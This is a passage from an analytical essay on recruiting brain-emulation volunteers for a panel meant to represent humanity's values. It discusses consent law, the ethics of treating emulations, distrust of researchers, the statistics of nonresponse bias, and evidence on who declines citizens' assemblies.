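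Fear of death could therefore make people either more or less willing to be scanned. *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which people who were anxious about death were more accepting of uploading, presumably because some saw it as an escape. People who fear death and think of themselves as living bodies would be the most likely to refuse, and they could hold any political views. The young, the healthy and parents of small children would have the most to lose. A post-mortem scan would meet this objection almost completely, as long as the volunteer trusted the organisers to wait.

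### The right to say no

An invitee may also refuse without any theory of the self. Competent adults have the right to decide what others do to their bodies without justifying their decisions, and other people's needs do not normally override that right. The English Court of Appeal held in 1997 that a competent patient may refuse treatment for rational reasons, irrational reasons or none at all, even if the patient will die as a result. In *McFall v. Shimp* (1978), a Pennsylvania judge called a man's refusal to donate bone marrow to his fatally ill cousin morally indefensible, but would not order an invasion of the man's body to save another person. If a court won't compel a fairly safe procedure to save a relative, it is hard to see how one could compel a brain scan to benefit humanity in general.

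Someone who thinks that the panel will decide humanity's future might compare compulsory scanning to conscription, since many states force citizens to risk their lives in war and the panel might seem at least as important. But conscripts have a good chance of surviving, many countries exempt conscientious objectors, and no single invitee's brain is indispensable. The case for compulsion is stronger after death, since coroners in many countries can order an autopsy against the family's wishes. But a coroner needs that particular person's body to find out how they died.

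A non-destructive scan would not injure a person but would still record their memories and thoughts. Some courts have begun to treat such data almost as part of the person. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells brain-reading headsets, to delete the data it had collected from a former senator.

Bodily integrity is the reason here most widely shared across worldviews. A feminist who defends abortion and a conservative who opposes compulsory vaccination can both appeal to it. If people refused only because they disliked intrusion, the panel might lose many of them without losing any one outlook. But since refusers don't owe anyone an explanation, an organiser may never find out whether someone who just says "no" has an objection that many members of their community share.

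### Why consent might not make the scan legal

People have a right to refuse a destructive scan but no matching right to undergo one. In most countries consent is no defence to killing. German law, for example, treats killing people at their own express and earnest request as a lesser crime than murder, but still punishes it with six months to five years in prison. Doctors and courts recognise death by the loss of circulation or brain function, and a destructive scan ends both. A scientist who destructively scanned a healthy volunteer's brain could not expect to be acquitted because the resulting emulation later approved.

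One could argue that if people may refuse a scan without giving a reason, they should also be free to accept one when they have a good reason. Legislators have usually worried more about pressure and mistakes, because nobody can undo a death if the consent turns out to have been confused or coerced. That worry is serious here, since organisers would want the brain and many volunteers would be relying on a disputed theory of survival.

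Laws on assisted dying would help very few volunteers. A Dutch doctor who ends a patient's life must be satisfied that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Oregon requires a terminal illness that doctors expect to kill the patient within six months, and the patient has to take the drug themselves. A healthy person who wants to serve on a panel meets neither standard. Swiss criminal law is looser, because it punishes helping with a suicide only if the helper has selfish motives. Germany's Constitutional Court held in 2020 that the right to a self-determined death is not limited to the sick. But in both countries the person who wants to die, not the scanning team, has to perform the final act. At most, the team might preserve and scan the brain after death, and a Swiss prosecutor could still ask whether people who needed that brain had selfish motives for helping.

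In 2018 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the start-up Nectome planned to connect terminally ill people to a heart-lung machine and pump preservatives into their arteries while they were under anaesthesia. Nectome believed that California's assisted-dying law would permit this, but that seems doubtful because the law requires patients to take the lethal drug themselves.

Anders Sandberg argues in *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014) that volunteering to be scanned while alive amounts to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of failure. He doubts that even liberal countries will soon accept science as a reason for it, though he thinks terminally ill people would have a better claim. If organisers relied on assisted-dying laws, most of their volunteers would be seriously ill people who approve of assisted dying and come from a few mostly rich countries. People who don't qualify under those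 laws would be excluded before they had a chance to refuse.

### Consenting for the copy

Someone who expected the scan to be legal and painless might still worry about the emulation. If the emulation is me, I will be the one living on somebody else's computer. If it is another person, I am agreeing to that life on their behalf. Either way, I should agree only if I have good reason to think the emulation will be treated well.

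Sandberg explains why that is hard to promise. Anyone with access to the computer could erase, change or secretly copy an emulation, and the emulation might never know. He expects the law would at first treat an emulation made after death as the property of the institution that made it, in which case it could not go to court on its own behalf.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe what an organisation might do with such power. They imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds by averaging the brain scans of thousands of eager volunteers. The company tests whether Emma is safe by making her believe she has escaped, and when she makes a bad choice, it erases her memory and adjusts her brain. It resets her to the states in which she works best, deletes many of her copies, and sells her labour. Bradley and Saad count ten kinds of wrong here, among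 them deception, brainwashing, confinement and destruction. They don't predict that every emulation will suffer all ten, or claim that it is impossible to make an emulation safe ethically.

An emulated deliberator would be a copy of one person and would have a different job from Emma's, but its organisers might be tempted to do some of the same things as her makers. They might rewind a panel member who had become tired or stubborn, or run 50 copies and keep the one whose conclusions they liked. Emma's makers also give her an aversion to reflecting on her own values, because they think such reflection is dangerous. A panel whose members had that aversion could not do its work, so organisers would have to leave their deliberators freer than Emma and accept more risk.

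One reply is that nobody agrees to be born, and we don't usually blame parents for that. Bradley and Saad answer that good parents plan to love a child for its own sake, while Emma's makers create her to be useful. A panel's organisers would also be creating emulations to be useful. A better reply is that a volunteer would know the emulation better than any guardian has known a ward, because it would start with all the volunteer's memories and values. People already write instructions for when they can't speak for themselves. But an emulation could speak for itself, and after a century of experience it might want something else. Koene (2006), in *Scope and Resolution in Neural Prosthetics*, asks whether it is acceptable to run several copies of a person at once, and leaves open whether this is a matter of personal choice. If it is, the copies would seem to have a say as well.

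Organisers could let every emulation leave the panel and live on safely somewhere else. They would have to check that any emulation's wish to stay was its own because, as Bradley and Saad point out, consent means little if someone has engineered it. The right to leave could bias the panel a second time, because members who hated being emulations, or who came to reject the panel's authority, would be the most likely to leave.

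This objection is strongest for people who think emulations can be conscious, whereas the fear of dying in the scan is strongest for people who doubt it. In the PhilPapers survey, 39% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27% rejected it or leaned against it. Someone who thinks of the copy as an elaborate recording can agree to a post-mortem scan without worrying about how the copy will feel. So even if organisers removed the danger to the volunteer, they could still lose some of the people who care most about the welfare of digital minds. The panel would very likely have to decide how to treat such minds, and it would have fewer members inclined to protect them.

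### Distrust of the organisers

Every safeguard so far depends on somebody keeping a promise. A person from a community that doctors or scientists have abused could argue as follows.

1. Once my brain has been scanned, I cannot check or control what the organisers do with the record.
2. Institutions with that kind of power have misused it on people like me.
3. These organisers have not shown that they are different.
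4. So I should not give them my brain.

Distrust of researchers has historical grounds. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of Black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, and withheld treatment even after penicillin had become standard. Other cases more closely resemble copying a brain. In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took cells from the tumour of Henrietta Lacks, a Black patient, without telling her that they would use them for research. Laboratories around the world still grow and sell those cells. In the 1990s members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe in Arizona, gave university researchers blood for what they understood to be a diabetes study. Researchers also used it to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins, and the findings on origins contradicted the tribe's own account. The university paid a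 settlement and returned the samples in 2010. A brain scan would be harder to return than blood because nobody can be sure of having returned every copy of a file.

An organiser might reply that these abuses led to ethics committees and stricter consent rules, and that today's scientists are not to blame for them. This is fair, but it only weakens the third premise, because the rules protect living research subjects and it is unclear whether they would cover an emulation. Organisers would do better to give up some control, for example by letting a community keep its members' emulations on its own computers, with the power to shut them down. They could also point out that a community that stays away leaves the decisions to the people it distrusts. But someone who suspects that the organisers would edit the emulations could answer that taking part is worse than staying away, because the edited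 copies would appear to give the community's consent.

Distrust can arise without a history of abuse. Thornton and colleagues note that people in earlier surveys worried about hackers taking control of brain implants, and many people of all faiths and parties distrust governments or technology companies. But distrust is likely to be strongest in communities that remember being abused. Members of these communities may also have firmer views than most about consent and about how much power any institution should have, and a panel on humanity's values could hardly avoid these questions. A later section examines how much distrust affects donation. Unlike a belief about survival, distrust can change in response to how organisers behave, though probably over decades.

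## How far quotas and weighting can correct for refusal

Survey researchers have dealt with refusal for decades, so an organiser could reasonably ask why brain scans need special treatment. Many people ignore questionnaires, some for reasons connected with the answers they would have given, yet governments still get usable figures on health and employment from those who reply. If scans are no different, the organiser doesn't have to persuade objectors. The invitation lottery reaches every group in proportion to its size, so the organiser only has to send enough invitations, find out which groups accept less often, and make up the shortfall with quotas or with weights that count some volunteers more than others. Objections to scanning would then matter only because they lower some groups' acceptance rates.

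Much of this is correct, and a little algebra helps to find the part that isn't.

### What the bias depends on

Let y be whatever the panel should reproduce. For a belief, y is 1 for a person who holds it and 0 for a person who doesn't, so the average of y is the share of people who hold the belief. Let m be the refusal rate, meaning the share of invited people who do not accept, for whatever reason. Let a be the average of y among acceptors and r the average among refusers. The average for everyone is then (1 − m)a + mr. Subtracting this from a gives the non-response bias:

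bias = m × (a − r)

In the overworked firm from the first section, m is 0.6, a is 0.25 and r is 0.50. The bias is 0.6 × (0.25 − 0.50) = −0.15, so the firm's figure is 15 percentage points too low. Smith (1981) used the same split between respondents and nonrespondents to study an American social survey in *The Hidden 25 Percent*. He called the relationship simple and well defined, but its actual impact "ill known", because r is the one quantity the survey does not measure.

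The formula sorts people into acceptors and refusers, but someone might refuse an invitation in a bad week and accept it in a better one. So let p be the probability that a given person would accept if invited, and p̄ the average of p over the whole population. With many invitations, the bias is approximately

bias = cov(p, y) / p̄

The covariance, cov(p, y), is the average of py minus the average of p times the average of y. It is zero if people with high and low values of y are equally likely to accept. In the firm, p is 0.25 for overworked employees and 0.5 for the rest, so the covariance is 0.10 − 0.40 × 0.40 = −0.06. Dividing by the average p of 0.40 gives −0.15 again.

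Under both formulas, a very high refusal rate may do no harm, and surveys offer some evidence that this happens. In *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias*, Groves and Peytcheva (2008) collected 59 studies with information about nonrespondents, for example from official records on everyone in the sample or from later attempts to reach those who had not replied. They found very little correlation between a survey's nonresponse rate and its bias, according to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013). The finding may depend partly on the method. The 59 studies supplied 959 estimates, and the survey blog *Response Rates and Responsive Design* (2017) describes a later analysis in which Brick and Tourangeau gave each study a single score. Their results varied somewhat with how they calculated the score. Still, nobody can infer a panel's bias from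 its acceptance rate alone.

The National Research Council also describes a comparison by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew ran one survey in its usual way, with a 25% response rate, and another over a much longer period, with a 50% response rate. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 items and differed by 4 to 8 points on the other seven.

But these surveys asked people for a little of their time. People refuse such requests largely because they are busy or bored, which has little to do with most of the questions. Someone who refuses a scan because they believe copies have no souls is acting on a belief that the panel may have to discuss. The closest parallel in the National Research Council's review is a set of surveys on volunteering. Volunteers are also more willing to answer surveys, so the surveys overrepresent them. Weighting by age,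 sex and similar traits can't remove the error, because volunteers answer more readily within each demographic group too. By contrast, a survey on adult education had too many women, and weighting by sex solved the problem.

The same panel could therefore be accurate on one question and badly wrong on another, and sending more invitations would not remove the error. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, wrote the error of a sample average as the product of three terms:

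error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

For a lottery, f is the share of people who would accept if invited, σ is the standard deviation of y across people, and ρ is the correlation between y and accepting. This is the covariance formula again, with the covariance written as the product of a correlation and two standard deviations, and it does not include the number of invitations.

Even a tiny ρ can make a very large sample inaccurate. Meng estimated from a large survey on the 2016 American presidential election that the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it was about −0.005. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million self-selected voters, 1% of the electorate, would be about as accurate as answers from 400 people chosen at random. Suppose that half of humanity holds some view, and that 1.5% of those who hold it would accept a scan, against 0.5% of everyone else. The correlation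 is only about 0.05, but three-quarters of the volunteers would hold the view. An estimate from a million volunteers would on average be no more accurate than one from four people chosen at random, provided all four answered.

Meng's calculation is about raw averages, which no competent organiser would use. But even a competent organiser can't learn ρ from the volunteers, since all of them accepted. Meng could calculate it because the election result was a count of how everyone had voted. No such count exists for beliefs about copies and souls, so an organiser would need some other source of information about refusers.

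### Giving each person an equal chance

The best-developed form of the correction that optimists propose comes from work on citizens' assemblies. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) presents a method meant to give everyone in the population nearly the same chance of a seat, even though some people are much more likely to volunteer than others.

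Suppose the population has n people, the organiser invites L of them at random, and the panel has k seats. A person's chance of being invited is L/n, and their chance of accepting is p. The organiser then selects each volunteer with a probability inversely proportional to p, approximately k/(L × p). L and p cancel when these three probabilities are multiplied, so everyone has the same chance of a seat, k/n. People from groups that rarely volunteer are more likely to be selected once they do, which offsets their lower chance of volunteering.

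The organiser has to estimate p without any record of the traits of people who throw the letter away. Flanigan and colleagues did this by comparing the volunteers with the respondents to a general population survey. If a fifth of the population has some trait but only a tenth of the volunteers do, people with that trait probably accept at about half the average rate. Their model multiplies these effects together, treating each trait as a separate possible reason for staying away.

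Flanigan and colleagues tried the method on Climate Assembly UK, a panel of 110 people that met in 2020. Invitations had reached about 60,000 people, and the analysis used 1,715 volunteers. On average, the method gave every group in the main analysis within one seat of its proportional share. They also simulated a population of 60 million, and nearly everyone's chance of a seat came close to the fair one. The selection program that the organisers' contractor used at the time gave some people less than half their fair chance, typically because they belonged to several groups that rarely volunteer. Ordinary quotas can miss such people, since a panel may have enough women and enough young people but too few young women.

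The correction needs two conditions:

1. Everyone has some chance of accepting, so p is never zero.
2. Within each group that the organiser measures, accepting is unrelated to the values the panel should represent.

Flanigan and colleagues assume the first outright, and the second follows from their assumption that p depends only on measured traits. The simulation was built on both assumptions, so its success confirms the arithmetic but does not show whether real refusers resemble real acceptors.

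The climate assembly came close to failing the first condition. Only four volunteers said they were "not at all concerned" about climate change, though their share of the population entitled them to 6.5 seats. Flanigan and colleagues left this trait out of their main analysis. When they put it back, 754 of 1,000 simulated pools of volunteers had fewer than the six unconcerned people that the quota required. Their remedy was to invite far more people. In a simulation with 600,000 recipients instead of 60,000, the method could again give everyone a roughly equal chance. So if a group accepts very rarely, the organiser may be able to solve the problem by sending more invitations.

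### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A population consists of three groups, A, B and C. A might be largely secular, and C might be a religious community with strict rules about the dead. The organiser sends 100,000 invitations.

| Group | Share of population | Acceptance rate | Volunteers | Share of volunteers | Invited people per volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
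| A | 50% | 4% | 2,000 | 75.8% | 25 |
| B | 30% | 2% | 600 | 22.7% | 50 |
| C | 20% | 0.2% | 40 | 1.5% | 500 |

The overall acceptance rate is 2.64%. If the organiser filled 100 seats by drawing volunteers at random, C would get one or two seats instead of 20.

Inverse-probability selection corrects this completely. The last column shows 1/p, the number of invited people each volunteer represents. For a panel of 100, a volunteer from A has a 2.5% chance of a seat, one from B has 5% and one from C has 50%. Multiplying each chance by the group's acceptance rate gives invited people in every group the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a seat. A simple quota of 50 seats for A, 30 for B and 20 for C has the same effect here.

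The repair also costs very little compared with scanning and running 100 brains. Finding 20 volunteers from C takes 50,000 invitations on average, or about 70,000 for a 95% chance of success. If members of C who accept think like those who refuse, the optimist is right and the objections to scanning have done no lasting harm to the panel.

Now suppose that 80% of C's refusers believe copies have no right to settle humanity's values, but only 10% of C's acceptors and nobody in A or B believe this. Almost everyone in C refuses, so about 16% of the population holds the view. Only four of the 2,640 raw volunteers (0.15%) hold it. The quota helps by giving C 20 seats, but only 10% of the people who could fill those seats hold the view. On average, 2% of the panel therefore holds it, an eighth of its share of the population, even though the quota is met exactly.

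The first formula explains the gap if one applies it inside C. The refusal rate there is 0.998, and the difference between acceptors and refusers is 0.10 − 0.80, so C's members on the panel under-report the view by about 70 points. C is a fifth of the population, which makes the whole panel 14 points too low. In general, after a perfect quota, the remaining bias is the sum over all groups of

group's share of the population × group's refusal rate × (a − r within the group)

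A quota puts the right number in the first term and does nothing about the other two.

Two seats in 100 is also only an average. Twenty volunteers drawn from a pool in which 10% hold the view will include no one who holds it about 12% of the time. A single good advocate might be enough to make everyone in a deliberation consider the objection, but if the 100 members talked in ten groups of ten, two advocates could be present in at most two of the groups. If the panel voted, they would have two votes instead of 16.

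A higher acceptance rate could increase the bias. Suppose a friendlier letter doubles acceptance in C to 0.4%, but all the additional volunteers are people who do not hold the view. Then 5% of C's acceptors hold it, and the view's share of the quota panel falls from 2% to 1%. The National Research Council cites research suggesting that in ordinary surveys, too, extraordinary efforts to get answers from reluctant people may increase the bias of some estimates. Changing who accepts, which a later section discusses, would help only if it brought in people who hold the missing views.

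### Measuring the view itself

An obvious improvement is to set the quota on the view instead of on membership of C. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment without refusals, reported in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026). Researchers drew panels of 40 from 1,151 survey respondents and measured roughly how many seats would have to go to different people for each panel to match all the respondents on concern about climate change. The average was 3.8 seats for panels drawn at random. Demographic quotas did not reduce it, and adding quotas on political party, which is correlated with climate concern, reduced it only to 3.6. Quotas on climate concern itself reduced it to 1.4.

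An organiser who fears losing people who reject the authority of copies should ask about that belief directly rather than use religion or region as a proxy. This would require a second survey to find out how many people hold the belief. Many people who refuse the scan might still agree to the survey, since answering questions is a far smaller request than a brain scan.

In the invented example, the organiser would learn that 16 of 100 seats should go to people who hold the view. Only one in 25,000 people invited both holds it and accepts, so filling the seats would take about 400,000 invitations. A worldwide project could send that many. But each of the 16 members would have volunteered to be copied in order to help settle humanity's values, despite believing that copies have no right to settle them. Some might join to argue that the panel should dissolve itself. Others might hold the view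 too loosely for it to stop them accepting, and a firm refuser would hardly recognise them as allies.

The second condition therefore recurs within the smaller group. The organiser could also ask how strongly people hold the view and set quotas on the answers. Each new question makes acceptors and refusers within a group more alike, but it also divides the population into more groups, some of which will have very few volunteers. The organiser can also miss the reason that mattered, because people do not always know or admit why they refused.

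Small groups can also become underrepresented after selection. Data on 25 citizens' assemblies in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) show that members of some groups drop out more often than others, which breaks quotas that the panel met when it was selected. Organisers usually protect against this by choosing alternates, but an organiser who had found exactly 20 volunteers from C would have none to choose. With post-mortem scans, volunteers and their families would also have decades to change their minds.

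### Groups that never accept

If nobody in C would accept on any terms, p is zero, 1/p is undefined, and no number of invitations will produce a volunteer from C. Flanigan and colleagues acknowledge in a parenthesis that a person who is certain to refuse "cannot be guaranteed anything". With no one from C, the volunteers would be about 77% from A and 23% from B. Weighting could correct the ratio of A to B to 62.5% to 37.5%, but the panel would be the same whether everyone in C held the missing view or no one did.

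The organiser could leave C's seats empty and state that the panel represents only people willing to be scanned. Or the organiser could fill the seats with members of B who resemble people in C by age, region and education. The second option assumes that people who match on these traits share the same values even when they belong to different communities. With no volunteers from C, the panel would include nobody whose answers could show that this assumption is wrong.

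In practice it is hard to tell "never" from "hardly ever". If 20,000 members of C received an invitation and none accepted, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 0.015%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate the organiser would find 20 volunteers after roughly 670,000 invitations. A lottery for all of humanity could find volunteers at much lower acceptance rates. A faith with a billion members would supply 1,000 volunteers even if only one member in a million would accept. So the first condition probably holds for large worldviews, but a community of 5,000 people that almost always refused would most likely supply no one.

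But if only one member in a million volunteers, those who do are likely to be unusual in other ways. They may be about to leave the faith, interpret its teachings in a way that few others do, or have quarrelled with their families. As a group's acceptance rate falls, the correction depends more on the second condition, and that condition becomes less believable.

Emulation would also allow a shortcut that citizens' assemblies don't have. If C supplied only one volunteer, the organiser could fill all of C's seats with 20 copies of that person's emulation. The method of Flanigan and colleagues has to keep each volunteer's chance of selection at or below 100%, and copying would remove that limit. But all 20 copies would start with the same person's beliefs, so someone with unusual views could end up representing a fifth of humanity.

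### What 2.64% acceptance proves by itself

The optimist might say that all this is speculation about refusers, who may after all be much like acceptors. A way to avoid speculating in either direction is to ask what the volunteers prove if one assumes nothing about everybody else. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, gives the answer. Let f be the acceptance rate and s the share of acceptors who hold a view. The share in the whole population is lowest if no refuser holds the view and highest if every refuser does, so it lies between

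s × f and s × f + (1 − f)

The distance between the two bounds is 1 − f, the refusal rate, whatever the volunteers believe. In the invented example it is 97.36 percentage points. If half the volunteers hold a view, between 1.3% and 98.7% of the population holds it. Only 0.15% of volunteers hold the view that copies have no right to settle humanity's values, so the bounds for that view are 0.004% and 97.4%. The true figure is 16%, but the bounds exclude almost no other figure. They ignore sampling error, so even an unlimited number of invitations would not narrow them.

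By the same reasoning, a survey with a 60% response rate leaves a gap of 40 points, but people still use such surveys because they don't believe the extremes. Manski (2016), in *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse*, points out that official statistics usually rest on the assumption that nonresponse is random after accounting for measured traits, which is the second condition again. Horowitz and Manski (1995) add that, except in special cases, incomplete answers can't give a single figure without an untestable assumption. Brain scans and employment surveys therefore have the same logical problem, but employment surveys lose a smaller share of people, and their nonrespondents have less reason to differ on the question.

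Under what Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. The organiser can choose an assumption between the extremes of assuming nothing and assuming that refusers match acceptors. If the organiser had good grounds to think that only members of C hold the view, the upper bound would fall from 97.4% to about 20%.

The organiser could also shrink the gap by collecting more data. Suppose that 60% of the people who refuse the scan agree to fill in a questionnaire, and that 80% of those from C say that copies have no right to settle humanity's values. Even if everyone who ignored the questionnaire disagreed, at least 9.6% of the population would hold the view. The organiser could calculate this minimum without knowing why people refuse, provided the answers were honest. It would prove that a panel in which only 2%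 held the view had lost most of the people who hold it.

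## Who declines a citizens' assembly

Citizens' assemblies already recruit by invitation lottery, but they ask for a few days of people's time instead of a brain scan. Deliberative Democracy Digest's *Debating Sortition* describes a typical mailing as 10,000 invitations and participation as voluntary, unlike jury service. Most people decline or never answer, even though taking part doesn't endanger anyone's life or break any burial rule. Assemblies therefore show how far a panel can differ from the public when the organiser asks only for time.

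### How many people accept

Organisers calculate acceptance rates in different ways, which makes the rates hard to compare. They may count replies, formal acceptances or people who came. Some divide that count by the number of letters they sent, and others by the number of people they reached on the phone. *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (Jacquet, 2017) lists published rates from 1% for some American events to 30% for the Australian Citizens' Parliament. The table uses Jacquet's figures for Belgium, Canada and the Netherlands. The rate for the Good Council, an Austrian assembly on wealth, comes from *Participation in the Good Council* (Haselmayer, 2025).

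| Assembly | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| G1000, Belgium, 2011 | People who agreed to come, out of those contacted by phone | 3% |
| G100, a Belgian municipality, 2014 | People who came (three), out of 115 phone numbers called | 2.6% |
| Climate Citizens Parliament, a Belgian province, 2015 | Volunteers, out of 2,500 letters | 3% |
| British Columbia, electoral reform, 2004 | Replies to invitation letters | 7.4% |
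| Dutch Civic Forum, electoral reform, 2006 | Replies to invitation letters | 6.2% (another count gives 8%) |
| Climate Assembly UK, 2020 | Volunteers, out of people the letters reached | About 3% |
| Good Council, Austria, 2024 | Registrations, out of 10,000 letters | 14.2% |

The 3% figure for the G1000 is ambiguous because Jacquet describes it once as people who agreed to come and once as people who came. The difference matters because only about 70% of those selected turned up. The comparable figures are 63% for British Columbia and 52% for the Dutch forum.

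The Good Council's rate is high for an assembly that asked for six weekends. The heiress Marlene Engelhorn set it up to discuss the distribution of wealth and to give away €25 million of her inheritance. It paid members €1,200 per weekend. Austria's official climate assembly paid €100, and according to Haselmayer people were less than half as willing to join it. The money probably helped, but the Good Council also got international news coverage, and nobody could overrule its members' decision.

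Many more people say they would join a citizens' assembly than accept a real invitation. The Loop's *Can citizens’ assemblies save our ailing democracies?* reports an Irish survey in which 54.5% said they would very probably take part. No assembly in the table had an acceptance rate close to that. Surveys that ask whether people would upload their minds may overstate real acceptance in the same way.

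### Why people say no

Jacquet interviewed 34 people who had declined to join one of the three Belgian assemblies, for between 45 minutes and two hours each. He grouped their answers into six reasons without fixing the categories in advance, and many interviewees gave more than one reason. In the table, "often" means a reason came up more than ten times. The last column is an interpretation and not part of Jacquet's study.

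| Reason | Typical explanation | Frequency | Circumstance or conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict of schedule | A wedding, a course or a relative in hospital | Often | Circumstance |
| Focus on private life | Weekends are for the children, or work comes first | Often | Both |
| No impact | The assembly has no means of influencing anything | Often | Conviction |
| Feeling incompetent | Politics is for specialists | Less often | Conviction |
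| Dislike of public meetings | Discomfort in groups, fear of mockery | Less often | Mostly temperament |
| Political alienation | Politicians are all the same and consultation is manipulation | Less often | Conviction |

Only the first reason is purely circumstantial, and even then some interviewees admitted that the clash had given them an easy excuse, while others were sorry to miss the event. Some self-employed people who said they were too busy regarded work as a moral duty that came before politics, and would presumably have declined on any date. A construction worker who felt incompetent said he would give his opinion on a new roundabout, but not on how to organise social security.

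People who decline because of a prior commitment, such as a wedding, probably have much the same politics as everyone else, so their refusals cause little bias. Refusals from alienation are more likely to cause bias, because alienation is a belief about who holds power and whether they listen. Alienated interviewees saw no difference between the official climate assembly and the two that citizens had organised themselves, because they assumed that "the political system" was behind all three.

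Jacquet picked his interviewees for variety, so we can't estimate from his study what share of refusers had each reason. About 57% of the people he contacted agreed to an interview, and the most hostile refusers may well have turned him down too. Those who had declined the G1000 were also recalling a decision from at least three years earlier.

None of the six reasons is religious, but this is very little evidence of how believers would respond to a request to scan their brains. The assemblies discussed subjects such as immigration, climate and the future of a small town, and it is hard to think of a common religious rule against discussing them.

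### What quotas leave out

Without quotas, assemblies attract people who already have advantages. *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* reports that members of Lisbon's assembly, which did not use stratified selection, were more educated and more likely to have white-collar jobs than other residents. King's College London reports that in Belgium's permanent assemblies, more educated people and those from less remote areas accept invitations more often. Quotas can correct these differences fairly easily, but they may leave differences in opinion.

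University graduates registered for Austria's Good Council at 2.3 times their share of the population, and people with only compulsory schooling at 0.38 times theirs. People who thought the country's wealth was fairly distributed made up 13% of registrations, although their share of the population entitled them to 12 of the 50 seats. The organisers set quotas on nine traits, including this opinion, and filled those 12 seats easily because they had 191 candidates for them. Haselmayer found that the panel's composition was off by only 1.5 percentage points on average.

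In *The Good Council*, Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025) surveyed the assembly's members, along with 305 volunteers who did not get a seat and 1,002 people from the general population. Comparing the unselected volunteers with the population shows who volunteers. Because an algorithm chose the members partly at random, differences between them and the unselected volunteers mainly show the effects of taking part.

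Disslbacher and colleagues found that the volunteers were to the left of the public, even after adjusting for the traits used in the selection. On a scale from 0 to 1, the unselected volunteers' support for taxing wealth and inheritances was 0.106 higher than the population's. Taking part in the council barely changed that support (0.0002). After the council, the members were 0.138 above the population, so the quotas had not made them typical. One explanation is that people who think wealth is fairly distributed, but still apply to a council founded by a campaigner for wealth taxes, hold that opinion less firmly than those who throw the invitation away.

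The exact size of these gaps is uncertain. Only 38 members completed the survey after the council, the unselected volunteers had also chosen to be studied, and the population sample was not random.

In *Who's in the Room?*, Daw compared members of Sweden's first two national assemblies with the public, using questions that members answered before deliberating and that national surveys also asked. The assembly on food policy used only geographical and demographic quotas. Its members differed significantly from the public on 9 of 16 questions, and were more concerned about the climate and more in favour of government intervention. The climate assembly also had quotas for voting intention and for how much people worried about the climate, and its members differed on only 3 of 26 questions. If Daw used the usual 5% threshold, about one of the 26 would have differed by chance.

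This supports the previous section's advice to set quotas on opinions directly. However, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the quotas, because the climate assembly also paid more and the two panels answered different questions. Even with quotas, the climate assembly was close to the public on a combined attitude score but did not cover the public's full range of attitudes, and the most extreme sceptics of climate policy were missing from both panels.

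Refusal may not be the only reason people with small worldviews were missing. Most assemblies have about 70 members or fewer, according to DemocracySpot's *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens’ assemblies and similar innovations* (2023). A random panel of 70 would miss a view held by 1% of the population about half the time, even if nobody refused. An organiser who wanted to include small worldviews would therefore need a much larger panel or reserved seats.

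Members of the Swedish climate assembly still differed in that they expected more jobs from the green transition, were keener on involving citizens in climate policy, and were more confident that they could personally make a difference. In *Representative Personalities?*, Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues report something similar from a second Austrian project, a series of nine one-day assemblies that met in autumn 2023 to discuss the pandemic and future crises. They measured locus of control, or how far people believe that their own actions, rather than luck or other people, determine what happens to them. On a five-point scale, 316 participants averaged 3.95, against 3.50 among 2,603 people in a population survey. Age may explain a little of the gap, because the survey was aimed at people under 60 and the assemblies were not.

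Some of the people whom quotas fail to bring in doubt that taking part achieves anything. An assembly on food policy can probably do without many people who distrust assemblies, but a panel deciding how much power such panels should have would need them.

The quotas and comparisons reported for these Belgian, Austrian and Swedish assemblies do not include religion. The closest measure of moral outlook is the Good Council's question about whether wealth is fairly distributed, which covers only one issue. These studies would not have detected it if devout people accepted less often, or if those who accepted were less strict than those who refused.

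### Changing who says yes

Bechtold and colleagues also tested whether different letters would attract different people, sending 14,999 invitations in three versions. The standard letter asked for people's ideas and solutions, another asked for their experiences, and a third stressed that the assembly needed different views, including those of people who are rarely heard. The third letter raised acceptance by about 17% over the standard one. The people it brought in also scored about 0.13 points lower on locus of control than those who received the standard letter. This difference is a useful gain from changing a few sentences, but it is small compared with the 0.45-point gap between participants and the public. The paper is a draft, so the figures may change.

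Payment seems to appeal to a different group. Before the Good Council first met, Haselmayer asked 302 members and other volunteers about their motives. Money mattered more to the unemployed and to people with little interest in politics. But everyone he asked had already volunteered, so the survey can't show how many people money would have persuaded to volunteer. Payment might bring in people who find politics boring, but it is less clear that it would bring in those who think the assembly is illegitimate.

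What happens at an assembly may also affect who declines. Kübler and Rochat, in *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies*, studied three Swiss municipalities where any citizen aged 16 or over can attend the local assembly and vote on laws and budgets. There is no lottery, and only 4 to 5% usually come, even though the decisions are binding. In 2020 the canton invited 9,000 randomly chosen voters to complete a survey, and 2,710 did. They rated how likely they would be to attend hypothetical assemblies whose features varied at random. Features that emphasised community made people more willing to attend, especially those who were otherwise disengaged. People also preferred a mixture of controversy and consensus to meetings that were all one or the other. As in the Irish survey, respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and far fewer might actually come.

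### When assemblies and voters disagree

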